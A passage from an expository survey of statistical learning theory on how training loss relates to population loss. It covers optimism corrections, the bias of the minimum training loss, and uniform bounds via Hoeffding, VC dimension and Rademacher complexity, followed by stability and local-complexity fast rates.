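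| Coefficients d | Training loss | New outputs, same inputs | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4.06 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 22.1 |

Mallows' correction gives the third column, which is accurate for 10 coefficients, a little low for 50 and far too low for 150. It is too low because the training inputs have little spread in some directions, so the data barely determine the coefficients there, and new inputs may extend further in those directions. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares the expected loss at new inputs is never below the expected loss at the old ones, whatever the distribution of the inputs and whether or not m is linear, provided that the noise is independent of the input. They also found that this result does not hold for every method. Ridge regression,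 which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, can have a lower variance at new inputs than at old ones if the shrinkage is heavy.

Chance variation cannot explain a training loss of 0.75. If the noise is normal, the best predictor's training loss has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.10, while the fitted predictor's has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.087.

For models without such formulas, optimism can still be estimated by simulation, because it is a difference of two averages. Luo and Zhu (2025) simulated the optimism of a three-layer neural network in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* and found that it behaved differently from that of the kernel models they compared it with.

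### Smooth models in general

A second-order expansion extends the regression result to any smooth model, provided that n is large compared with the number of parameters. Let θ be a vector of d parameters, let ℓ(Z, θ) be the squared error on a random example Z = (X, Y), and let θ\* be the parameters with the lowest population loss, L\*. Define two d × d matrices at θ\*:

- H, the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum;
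- J, the covariance matrix of the gradient of ℓ(Z, θ\*), which measures how much single examples disagree about the direction in which to move.

Suppose that θ\* is the only minimiser, lies in the interior of the parameter set, and has an invertible H. The gradient of the training loss at θ\*, written g, has mean zero and covariance J/n. Near θ\* the training loss is close to a quadratic with slope g and curvature H, whose minimum is at θ\* − H⁻¹g. Moving there lowers the training loss by about ½gᵀH⁻¹g. The population loss has zero slope at θ\*, so the same move raises it by about ½gᵀH⁻¹g. The mean of gᵀH⁻¹g is tr(H⁻¹J)/n, where tr is the trace, and therefore

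E[L_n(f̂)] ≈ L\* − tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n),

E[L(f̂)] ≈ L\* + tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n).

The optimism is about tr(H⁻¹J)/n. In a correct linear regression with constant noise, H is 2Σ and J is 4σ²Σ, where Σ = E[XXᵀ], so tr(H⁻¹J) = 2dσ². The expected training loss is then L\* − dσ²/n, and the expected test loss is about L\* + dσ²/n. With L\* = σ² = 1, d = 50 and n = 200, these are 0.75 and 1.25. The training figure is exact, but the test figure falls short of 1.34 because the expansion drops terms of order (d/n)². If the noise varies with the input, or the model is wrong, the trace can be larger or smaller than 2dσ², and counting parameters gives the wrong correction. Liu, in work on choosing neural network architectures, noted that Moody generalised Akaike's criterion for regression in 1992 and introduced the term "effective number of parameters".

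The 1/n rate requires a single best predictor. When several predictors tie, the bias can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, the rate at which random error shrinks. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2009) gives a minimal example. The task is to choose x between −1 and 1 to minimise the mean of ξx, where ξ is a standard normal variable. The mean is zero for every x, so every choice is optimal. On a sample, the minimiser is the endpoint with the opposite sign to the average of ξ, and the minimum is minus the absolute value of that average. The mean of this minimum is about −0.80/√n. The thousand equally good predictors behave the same way. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 4,000 examples raises their lowest training loss from about 0.86 to 0.93, which halves the bias. Bayraksan and Morton add that near-ties are common in optimisation, so the slower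 rate is a practical concern.

### Unbiased coefficients, biased loss

None of this means that the learned function is biased. In linear regression with a correct model, substituting Y = Aβ + ε into the formula for the coefficients gives

β̂ = β + (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀε.

The noise has mean zero given the inputs, so the coefficients and the prediction at every input are right on average. With 50 coefficients and 200 examples, the training loss of this unbiased fit is still 0.59 below its population loss on average. The loss is quadratic in the coefficient errors, so errors that cancel in the mean prediction do not cancel in the mean loss.

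Unbiasedness is special to this case. In a nonlinear model, the prediction is usually a curved function of sample averages, and Bayraksan and Morton give the standard approximation for its mean: if φ is smooth and Ȳ is the average of n outputs with mean μ and variance σ², then

E[φ(Ȳ)] ≈ φ(μ) + φ″(μ)σ²/(2n).

For example, suppose a quantity grows by an unknown factor θ each year, so that f(x) = θˣ after x years, and all n measurements, each with noise variance σ², come from the end of year one. Least squares estimates θ by the average measurement Ȳ and predicts Ȳ² for year two. This prediction has mean θ² + σ²/n. With θ = 10, σ² = 1 and n = 100, it averages 100.01 instead of 100. The bias is of order 1/n and is small compared with the random error, whose standard deviation is about 2.

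A wrong linear model with random inputs is also biased at order 1/n, relative to the best predictor in its class. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], let Y = X² without noise, and fit a line θx through the origin. The best slope is 3/4. With one example, the fitted slope is X, which averages 1/2. For large n, the average slope is approximately 3/4 − 0.15/n. The error comes from fitting a line to whichever part of the curve the sample covers.

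### What a high minimum shows

The downward bias makes a high minimum more informative than a low one. Let f_F again be the predictor in F with the lowest population loss. It does not depend on the sample, so Chebyshev's inequality applies to its training loss. On every sample min L_n ≤ L_n(f_F), so the minimum can exceed min L by ε only if L_n(f_F) does too. Therefore

P(min L_n ≥ min L + ε) ≤ P(L_n(f_F) ≥ L(f_F) + ε) ≤ v(f_F)/(nε²).

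The bound does not depend on the size of F or the number of parameters, because it applies Chebyshev's inequality to a single fixed predictor.

Suppose the lowest training loss in a class is 4 on 10,000 examples, and the residuals of f_F have κ = 3, as normal residuals do. The relative-error bound derived earlier implies that L_n(f_F) is at most 1.063 times L(f_F) with probability at least 95 per cent. So we can be at least 95 per cent confident that no predictor in the class has a population loss below 4/1.063, or about 3.76. If the loss variance is infinite, Markov's inequality still gives a lower limit of 4/20 = 0.2 at the same confidence.

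Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning*, develop this asymmetry. They treat the probability that the minimum training loss is too high separately from the probability that it is too low, and reduce the former to the behaviour of one best predictor, as above. In place of Chebyshev's inequality they use bounds of the type introduced by Sergei Bernstein, in which the failure probability falls exponentially. With probability at least 1 − δ,

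min L ≥ min L_n − √(2c log(1/δ)/n) − M log(1/δ)/n.

Here c can be made close to v(f_F), but the constant M then becomes larger. The squared error of f_F may be unbounded, but its upper tail must fall off at least exponentially, as it does for squared normal residuals. For v(f_F) = 2, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the leading term requires about 1,200 examples, compared with 4,000 from Chebyshev's inequality. If δ is one in a million, the leading term requires about 5,500 examples and Chebyshev's inequality requires 200 million.

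Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2017) had already proved a one-sided, dimension-free exponential bound for convex problems in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program*, but their condition on the tails of the loss excludes squared normal residuals. Wu and Yang's version covers them, and its leading term depends on the variance of the loss at a best predictor instead of the largest variance in the class.

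Wu and Yang conclude that a modest sample can quickly show that a class is inadequate for approximating a given function. Their example has no noise, so a high minimum training loss can only mean that no member of the class is close to the function. With noisy outputs, min L also contains σ², so a minimum of 4 might reflect an excellent class and very noisy data. The argument also requires the true minimum of the training loss, which a formula gives in linear regression. If a neural network's training stalls at a loss of 4, its class may still contain much better predictors that the training algorithm failed to find.

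A low minimum training loss is much weaker evidence. With 200 examples and 200 linearly independent input variables, linear regression reaches a training loss of zero even if the outputs are coin flips. Guigues and colleagues showed that for some convex problems, the minimum on the sample is close to the true minimum at a sample size that does not depend on the dimension, provided the parameters lie in a ball of fixed radius and the gradients are not too noisy. They also constructed such problems in which a minimiser on the sample can have a large excess loss when there are no more examples than parameters. In these problems, a low minimum is good evidence that the class contains a good predictor, but f̂ may not be that predictor. In general, Wu and Yang need a sample much larger than a measure of the dimension of the class to guarantee that min L is not far above the minimum training loss,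 because any member of the class might have an unusually low training loss.

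## Bounds for every candidate predictor at once (1963–2002)

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error in the training loss of a predictor chosen in advance, but the learned predictor f̂ depends on the sample. One solution is to bound the error for every predictor in F at the same time. The bound then holds for whichever predictor training picks, regardless of the rule used to pick it. This requires more data, and how much more depends on F.

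### The minimiser is one of the candidates

Suppose that on some sample

|L_n(f) − L(f)| ≤ ε for every f in F.

Since f̂ is in F, its generalisation gap is at most ε. Its excess loss is at most 2ε, because

L(f̂) ≤ L_n(f̂) + ε ≤ L_n(f_F) + ε ≤ L(f_F) + 2ε,

where f_F is again the predictor in F with the lowest population loss. The outer steps apply the supposition to f̂ and to f_F. The middle step holds because f̂ minimises the training loss. If the training algorithm stops at a loss η above the minimum, the same chain gives 2ε + η.

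This argument involves no probability. We must still bound the probability that a random sample violates the supposition, which means bounding the largest error over the class, sup |L_n(f) − L(f)|. (The supremum is the maximum, or the least upper bound if there is no maximum.) Uniform convergence means that this largest error tends to zero in probability as n grows.

### A million predictors

Suppose F contains M predictors and every loss lies in [0, 1], as the squared error does when outputs and predictions lie in [0, 1]. A quantity in [0, 1] is always within 1/2 of 1/2, so its variance is at most 1/4. For one fixed predictor, Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the failure probability by 1/(4nε²).

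The M training losses come from the same sample and so depend on each other. The union bound copes with this: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The probability that any of the M errors reaches ε is therefore at most M/(4nε²), and it is at most δ if

n ≥ M/(4δε²).

For M = 1,000,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, this means two billion examples, compared with 2,000 for a single predictor. Bloch calls a result of this kind pessimistic because it requires more examples than predictors.

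In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published a much stronger inequality for averages of bounded independent quantities. For losses in [0, 1] it is

P(|L_n(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Summing over M predictors gives 2M e^(−2nε²), which is at most δ if

n ≥ ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²).

The same million predictors now require about 3,500 examples. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, notes that no one improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added some missing factors.

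### What the exponential moment adds

Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's inequality applied to the squared deviation. Bloch points out that other increasing functions of the deviation may give tighter bounds. For example, with losses in [0, 1], the mean fourth power of L_n(f) − L(f) is at most 3/(16n²), so the failure probability for one predictor is at most 3/(16n²ε⁴). This bound falls as 1/n² instead of 1/n, so the sample size required for M predictors grows with √M instead of M.

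Hoeffding's inequality comes from an exponential function. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(L_n(f) − L(f) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λε) E[e^(λ(L_n(f) − L(f)))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and because the examples are independent, the mean of this product can be computed one factor at a time. Each factor's mean is E[e^(s(Z − E[Z]))], where Z is the loss on one example and s = λ/n. Hoeffding's lemma bounds this mean by e^(s²/8).

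Bloch gives two proofs of the lemma, one of which starts from the logarithm of the factor as a function of s. This function and its slope are both zero at s = 0. Its second derivative is the variance Z would have if each outcome's probability were multiplied by a weight proportional to e^(sZ). Z still lies in [0, 1] after this reweighting, so the variance is at most 1/4, and Taylor's theorem bounds the logarithm by s²/8.

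Multiplying n such factors gives e^(λ²/(8n)). The whole bound is smallest at λ = 4nε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Deviations in the other direction have the same bound, which gives the factor 2 in Hoeffding's inequality. The table shows the sample sizes that the three functions require when ε = δ = 0.05.

| Predictors M | Square (Chebyshev) | Fourth power | Exponential (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
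| 1 | 2,000 | 775 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 24,500 | 2,120 |
| 1 million | 2 billion | 775,000 | 3,501 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 24.5 million | 4,883 |

The choice hardly matters for a single predictor, but it does matter when the union bound multiplies the failure probability by M, because an exponentially small probability can remain small even when multiplied by a large factor.

Hoeffding's inequality requires fully independent losses with a known finite range, whereas Chebyshev's requires only uncorrelated losses with finite variance. If the losses lie in [0, B], the sample required by Hoeffding's inequality is B² times larger than for losses in [0, 1]. The inequality does not apply to the squares of normally distributed residuals, because they have no upper limit.

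Even with bounded losses, Hoeffding's inequality can require more examples than Chebyshev's. The house-price predictor discussed earlier has squared error 1 on 999 houses in 1,000 and 10,000 on the remaining one. To estimate its population loss of about 11 to within 10 per cent, with δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality requires about 1.65 million examples and Hoeffding's about 152 million. Hoeffding's bound depends on the range of the loss, which here is much larger than the standard deviation. Bernstein's inequality avoids this problem by using both.

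The bound needs the logarithm of M when the predictors' errors are independent. Suppose a million classifiers each guess every label by an independent coin flip. With 3,501 examples, each training loss has a standard deviation of 0.0085, and the largest of the million deviations is typically about five standard deviations, or 0.042, which is close to the bound of 0.05. Predictors in a real class, however, tend to fail on the same samples, and the union bound is looser for them because it counts each failure separately.

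The union bound gives no useful guarantee for a class with infinitely many members. A crude fix is to count only the predictors that a computer can store, since there are finitely many. Fifty 32-bit coefficients allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ predictors, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 223,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. Using 64-bit coefficients would double that number, although the extra digits barely change the predictions.

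### A second sample

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to count predictors by their outputs on the data. They had a draft of their results in July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. They published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). The 1968 note already mentions learning algorithms, a popular subject at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow (Bottou, 2013, *In hindsight*).

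Their theorem gives conditions under which the sample frequencies of all events in a family are close to their probabilities. If a classifier f has loss 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the event "f is wrong" has probability L(f) and sample frequency L_n(f).

The population loss depends on f at every possible input, which makes it hard to reduce the class to finitely many cases. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced it with the average loss L′_n(f) on a second, independent sample of n examples. People now call this a ghost sample, because it appears only in the proof and nobody has to collect it. If nε² ≥ 2, then

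P(sup |L_n(f) − L(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 P(sup |L_n(f) − L′_n(f)| ≥ ε/2).

To prove this, suppose the first sample contains a failure, so that some predictor f₀ has |L_n(f₀) − L(f₀)| > ε. The choice of f₀ depends on the first sample but not on the second, so for the second sample f₀ is a predictor fixed in advance. Chebyshev's inequality applies and gives

P(|L′_n(f₀) − L(f₀)| > ε/2) ≤ (1/4)/(n(ε/2)²) = 1/(nε²) ≤ 1/2.

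So with probability at least one half, L′_n(f₀) is within ε/2 of L(f₀), and it then differs from L_n(f₀) by at least ε/2. At least half of all failures therefore produce a difference of at least ε/2 between the losses on the two samples. Chebyshev's inequality is strong enough for this step because the step involves only one predictor and allows a failure probability of one half. For ε = 0.05, the condition nε² ≥ 2 requires at least 800 examples.

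The next step is to pool the 2n examples and ignore which sample each came from. Because the examples are independent draws from one distribution, every division of the pool into two halves is equally likely. A classifier's results on the pool form a list of 2n entries, each right or wrong, and two classifiers with the same list have the same L_n − L′_n for every division. Let m(2n) be the largest number of different lists that F can produce on any 2n examples.

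For one list, the difference between the halves depends only on which n entries a random draw without replacement puts in the first half. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bound the probability that it reaches ε/2 by 2e^(−nε²/8). The union bound over at most m(2n) lists and the factor 2 from the ghost sample then give

P(sup |L_n(f) − L(f)| > ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) e^(−nε²/8).

The number of predictors has dropped out of the bound, and the number of distinct behaviours on 2n examples has taken its place.

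### VC dimension

There are 2^r possible lists of right and wrong answers on r examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that m(r) either equals 2^r for every r or is at most the polynomial r^k + 1, where k is the first r at which m(r) is less than 2^r. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest r for which m(r) = 2^r. It equals k − 1, or infinity if m(r) = 2^r for every r.

Their example of linear classifiers shows how to find it. Let f answer "yes" when w·x ≥ 1, where w is a vector of d weights. Each input x defines a hyperplane w·x = 1 in the space of weights, and the answer at x changes only when w crosses it. So the number of behaviours on r inputs is the number of regions into which r hyperplanes cut the space. With two weights, the hyperplanes are lines in a plane. Two lines cut the plane into at most four regions, which is 2², but three lines cut it into at most seven, one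 short of 2³, so the VC dimension is 2. A hundred inputs allow at most 5,051 behaviours, out of about 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

The bound on m(r) has an odd history. The 1968 note stated it without proof, and Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published versions in 1972. Sauer told Bottou that he had heard it as a question from Paul Erdős, but no longer remembered where Erdős had said it came from. Sauer's version is the best possible:

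m(r) ≤ C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, V),

where V is the VC dimension and C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r.

If V is finite, m(2n) grows as a power of n, and the exponential factor eventually overwhelms it whatever the distribution of the data. Solving the bound for ε gives an error of order √(V ln(n/V)/n). Later proofs removed the logarithm. Wu and Yang quote the current form for losses in [0, 1]:

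E[sup |L_n(f) − L(f)|] ≤ K√(V/n),

where K is an absolute constant. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, as it does for a single predictor, and doubling the VC dimension takes twice as many.

The 1971 constants are far from sharp. For the linear classifiers with two weights and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 89,000 examples. The bound obtained by counting pairs of 32-bit weights and applying Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 9,600, because its exponent is 16 times larger. The VC bound has the advantage that it does not depend on how a computer stores the weights, and it also identifies which infinite classes are small enough.

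The squared loss is not simply right or wrong, but a short argument reduces it to events. If the squared error lies in [0, 1], then

L(f) = ∫₀¹ P((Y − f(X))² > t) dt,

and L_n(f) is the same integral with frequencies in place of probabilities. If the frequency and the probability of the event (Y − f(X))² > t differ by at most ε for every f and t, the two losses also differ by at most ε. The relevant VC dimension is then that of this larger family of events.

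VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters. For neural networks with N weights in L layers and piecewise linear units, Wu and Yang cite estimates that put the VC dimension between constant multiples of NL log(N/L) and NL log N. A useful bound for these networks therefore requires more training examples than weights. Many modern networks are trained on fewer examples than that, and the bound on their error can be larger than the maximum possible error.

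### Fitting coin flips

VC dimension is a worst case over all possible inputs. The actual inputs may be much easier to handle, for example if they all lie close to a line. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, studied measures of a class that depend on the distribution of the data. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let Zᵢ(f) = (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² be the loss of f on example i. The Rademacher complexity of the losses is

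R_n = E[sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ Zᵢ(f)],

where the supremum is over F and the mean is over the sample and the coin flips. (Bartlett and Mendelson's own definition has an extra factor of 2 and takes the absolute value of the sum.) It measures how closely the losses of some predictor in the class can follow pure noise. A class with one predictor has R_n = 0, because its losses are unrelated to the coin flips. For losses in [0, 1], R_n cannot exceed 1/2, which it reaches if some predictor always has loss 1 where the coin shows +1 and loss 0 where it shows −1.

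The ghost sample connects R_n to the generalisation gap. Rosasco, in *Learning bounds for ERM*, sets out the steps:

1. L(f) is the mean of L′_n(f) over the ghost sample, and the supremum of a mean is at most the mean of the supremum. Hence E[sup (L(f) − L_n(f))] ≤ E[sup (L′_n(f) − L_n(f))].
2. The difference L′_n(f) − L_n(f) is the average of Z′ᵢ(f) − Zᵢ(f), where Z′ᵢ(f) is the loss on ghost example i. Swapping example i with its ghost reverses the sign of term i but leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so multiplying each term by σᵢ does not change the mean of the supremum.
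3. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The two samples contribute R_n each, which gives E[sup (L(f) − L_n(f))] ≤ 2R_n.

This bounds the mean of the largest gap. On a particular sample the largest gap may be above its mean, and Hoeffding's inequality cannot limit the difference because a supremum is not an average of independent terms. Colin McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 can. Let h be a function of n independent quantities that changes by at most cᵢ when only the i-th quantity changes. Then

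P(h − E[h] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σᵢ cᵢ²).

Zhao (2020), in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, gives the same bound for deviations below the mean. If h is an average of quantities in [0, 1], every cᵢ is 1/n and the result is Hoeffding's inequality. Replacing one example also changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, since it changes each training loss by at most that much. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

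L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + 2R_n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 3,500 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.021 for any class, because the size of the class affects only R_n.

For linear predictors f(x) = w·x, the complexity can be small in any number of dimensions. Suppose w has length at most B and each input has length at most κ. The sum Σᵢ σᵢ w·xᵢ is largest when w has length B and points along Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so the complexity is B/n times the mean length of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. The cross terms in the squared length of this vector have mean zero, so its mean squared length is at most nκ² and its mean length is at most κ√n. The complexity is therefore at most Bκ/√n.

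Rosasco uses a contraction principle to get from predictions to losses. If changing a prediction changes the loss by at most C times as much, then R_n is at most C times the complexity of the predictions. With B = κ = 1 and outputs in [−1, 1], the squared loss has C = 4 and lies in [0, 4]. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.08 + 0.049, or about 0.13, regardless of the number of weights. By comparison, always predicting 0 has a loss of at most 1.

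Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training loss enforces such a limit on the weights. The minimum of the penalised loss is no higher than the loss of the zero predictor, which is at most 1 here, so ‖w‖² ≤ 1/λ. The bound on the gap therefore grows as λ shrinks. Rosasco remarks that in practice the error often does not blow up as λ shrinks, and attributes the mismatch to the rough bound on the norm.

Rademacher complexity can also be estimated from the data. Bartlett and Mendelson used McDiarmid's inequality to show that one sample and one sequence of coin flips give a good estimate. For classifiers with answers ±1, the calculation amounts to training on random labels. If the lowest error rate on random labels is 40 per cent, the term 2R_n is about 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the class can fit random labels perfectly, the term is 1 and the bound is useless. Finding the lowest error rate is hard for interesting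 classes, so Bartlett and Mendelson also derived rules for building up bounds from simpler classes. For example, adding all weighted averages of the predictors in a class leaves the complexity of its predictions unchanged.

### A class that contains every function

Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], every output is 1, and F contains every function with values in [0, 1]. For any sample, F contains the function that equals 1 at the sampled inputs and 0 elsewhere, which has a training loss of 0 and a population loss of 1. The largest gap between the two losses over F is therefore 1 for every n.

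All the bounds fail for the class of all functions with values 0 and 1. This class has m(r) = 2^r, so 4 m(2n) e^(−nε²/8) increases with n, and its Rademacher complexity stays at 1/2, the highest possible value. Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the open subsets of [0, 1] as another example with this growth. Tiny intervals around the n sample points form an open set with frequency 1 in the sample and a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

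Uniform convergence can still hold for some distributions when the VC dimension is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that it holds for a given distribution exactly when the expected base-2 logarithm of the number of behaviours on n random examples, divided by n, tends to zero. If the input can take only ten values and the output is a fixed function of it, even the class of all 0–1 functions has at most 2¹⁰ behaviours, so the ratio is at most 10/n and uniform convergence holds. If the ratio tends to a positive limit, for large n the sample very probably contains a fixed fraction of examples on which F can produce every possible behaviour, and uniform convergence fails.

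### When uniform convergence is necessary

Training-loss minimisation is consistent if its excess loss tends to zero as n grows. Uniform convergence is sufficient for consistency, by the 2ε argument, but whether it is also necessary depends on what the consistency guarantee must cover.

For classification, F must have finite VC dimension if one guarantee is to hold for all distributions. Suppose F has infinite VC dimension. Then for every n there are 2n inputs that F can label in every possible way. Let X be uniform on these inputs and choose their labels by coin flips. After n examples, a learner has seen at most half of the inputs, so a new input is unseen with probability at least one half, and the learner can only guess its label. The learner's expected error rate is therefore at least 1/4, although F contains a predictor that makes no errors. This holds for every learning algorithm,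 not only for training-loss minimisation. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes the same equivalence for regression with bounded squared loss, where the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension.

A particular algorithm can learn a particular distribution without uniform convergence. In the earlier example with outputs of 11 or 9, the minimiser that memorises the data and returns the sample mean elsewhere has an expected excess loss of 1/n, even though the largest gap over the class of bounded functions is infinite.

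Vapnik knew of a simpler exception, in which a class of any complexity includes one predictor whose loss is lower than every other predictor's on every possible example. Training always selects that predictor, so the excess loss is zero regardless of the others' gaps. To exclude such cases, he defined strict consistency, which requires that, for any chosen level, the lowest training loss among predictors with population loss at or above that level converge to the lowest population loss among them. He proved that strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, in which sup (L(f) − L_n(f)) tends to zero.

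Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that strict consistency excludes too much. In one of their examples, training chooses a vector h of length at most 1 in a space with infinitely many coordinates. Each data point reveals a random half of the coordinates, and the loss is the length of the revealed part of h plus (λ/2)‖h‖², with λ > 0. However large the sample, some coordinate almost surely remains unrevealed. The unit vector along it has training loss λ/2 and population loss 1/2 + λ/2, so the largest gap between the two losses is at least 1/2. But the training loss is smallest at h = 0, which also minimizes the population loss.

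This works for other distributions too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if the loss curves upwards at least as strongly as (λ/2)‖h‖² and changes by at most ρ per unit change in h, then with probability at least 1 − δ the minimiser's excess loss is at most 4ρ²/(δλn). Their proof shows that replacing one training example moves the minimiser by at most 4ρ/(λn), a property called stability, rather than bounding the gap for every h. Without the term (λ/2)‖h‖², the unit vector along the unrevealed coordinate would also minimise the training loss, with an excess loss of 1/2.

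## Faster rates and heavy tails for the squared loss (1998–2019)

Quadrupling the data halves most of the uniform bounds above on the excess loss. In linear regression with d coefficients, however, the excess loss itself is about dσ²/n, so it falls by a factor of four. The uniform bounds are loose here because they allow separately for the worst error in L_n(f̂) and in L_n(f_F). If f̂ and f_F are close, they make similar errors on each example, and much of the sampling error cancels in the difference L_n(f̂) − L_n(f_F). The uniform bounds also require losses with a limited range.

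### Two predictors on the same sample

Suppose that outputs and predictions lie in [0, 1]. The difference between the squared errors of f and g on one example factorises:

(Y − f(X))² − (Y − g(X))² = (f(X) − g(X)) (f(X) + g(X) − 2Y).

The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so the variance of the difference is at most 4‖f − g‖², as Li, Han and Jun (2026) point out in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*. If two predictors differ by 0.01 at every input, the difference between their training losses on 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, while each training loss alone can have a standard deviation of up to 0.005. Using this cancellation near the best predictor in a proof is called localisation.

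Bernstein's inequality, unlike Hoeffding's, takes advantage of a small variance. Let W be a random quantity with mean zero, variance v and |W| ≤ b. Expanding the exponential gives

E[e^(sW)] = 1 + s²v/2 + s³E[W³]/6 + …,

and the k-th moment of W is at most v·b^(k−2), so every term after the first is proportional to v. The same use of Markov's inequality as in Hoeffding's proof then leads to

P(average of n copies of W ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2v + 2bε/3)).

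Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average is at most

√(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + 2b ln(1/δ)/(3n).

If v is very small, the second term dominates, and it falls as 1/n. For the house-price predictor with rare mansions, this bound reduces the number of examples needed to estimate the population loss to within 10 per cent to about 630,000, from 1.65 million with Chebyshev's inequality.

Bernstein's inequality requires an upper limit on the variance, which is usually unknown. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, construct confidence intervals for the variance from the data. They average the squared distance of each observation from an estimate of the mean based on earlier observations. Errors in that estimate can only raise the expected average, so the upper limit on the variance remains valid. For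 large samples, the leading term of the interval's width is the same as if the mean and the fourth moment were known. The method requires a known range. For values in [0, 1], the upper limit exceeds the estimated variance by at least ln(1/δ)/n, even when all the observations are equal, because the sample may have missed rare extreme values.

### A fast rate for a million predictors

Let F contain M predictors, including the regression function m, so that the excess loss of f̂ is r², where r = ‖f̂ − m‖. The training loss of f̂ is no higher than that of m. Its excess loss is therefore at most the sampling error in the difference between the two losses. Li and colleagues bound this error for every ordered pair of predictors by combining Bernstein's inequality with a union bound. With v = 4r², b = 2 and a = √(ln(2M²/δ)/n), the result is

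r² ≤ 2√2·r·a + (4/3)a².

The distance r is on both sides. If r were large, the left-hand side would exceed the right, so the inequality limits r. Solving the quadratic gives r ≤ (√2 + √(10/3))a, and hence

excess loss ≤ 10.5 ln(2M²/δ)/n.

For M = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, this bound is 0.0033, while Hoeffding's inequality and the 2ε argument give 0.019. Comparing every predictor with m alone takes M comparisons instead of M², which reduces the 0.0033 to 0.0018. With four times as much data, the bound of 0.0033 falls to 0.0008 and Hoeffding's to 0.009. Below about 3,100 examples, Hoeffding's bound is smaller, although both are then above 0.1.

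### Local Rademacher complexity

For infinite classes, a local version of Rademacher complexity replaces the count of predictors. van der Laan credits this approach to work by Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson in 2005. Let G be the set of loss differences g between members of F and f_F, together with all the multiples tg for t between 0 and 1. The local complexity at radius r is

R_n(r) = E[sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(Zᵢ)],

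where the σᵢ are coin flips as before, Zᵢ is example i, and the supremum runs only over members of G with ‖g‖ ≤ r. The critical radius r_n is the smallest r with R_n(r) ≤ r².

R_n(r) measures how much better a predictor at distance about r from the best one can look by chance, and r² measures how much worse it actually is. Beyond the critical radius, the effect of chance is too small to offset that difference. Including the multiples tg ensures that R_n(r)/r never increases with r, so once r² exceeds R_n(r), it does so for every larger r.

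The argument also requires the variance of each loss difference to be at most c times the excess loss of the predictor, for some constant c. This is known as the Bernstein condition. If the losses are at most B, with B at least 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess loss is at most

C·c·(r_n² + B² ln(1/δ)/n),

where C is a universal constant that van der Laan does not specify. For linear predictors with d coefficients, R_n(r) is about r√(d/n), which equals r² at r² = d/n. This is the rate already found for linear regression. The table gives r_n² for several classes, with constants ignored, at n = 100,000.

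| Class | Order of r_n² | Value at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 50 coefficients | d/n | 0.0005 |
| Linear, 10 non-zero coefficients out of 1,000 | s ln(ep/s)/n | 0.0006 |
| Functions of one variable with two derivatives | n^(−4/5) | 0.0001 |
| Functions of three variables with two derivatives | n^(−4/7) | 0.0014 |

In the second row, s is the number of non-zero coefficients and p is the total number. The value of 1/√n is 0.0032. A smooth function of several variables is harder to learn than one of a single variable, and these rates no longer apply to functions with two derivatives and four or more variables.

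### Why convexity matters

When F contains m, the excess loss of f equals ‖f − m‖², and the Bernstein condition holds with c = 4 for values in [0, 1]. When F does not contain m, the condition still holds if F is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Moving from f_F a short way towards f then stays inside F and cannot lower the population loss, so the slope in that direction is not negative:

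E[(f(X) − f_F(X))(Y − f_F(X))] ≤ 0.

Expanding the square gives L(f) − L(f_F) ≥ ‖f − f_F‖², so a predictor with a small excess loss must be close to f_F.

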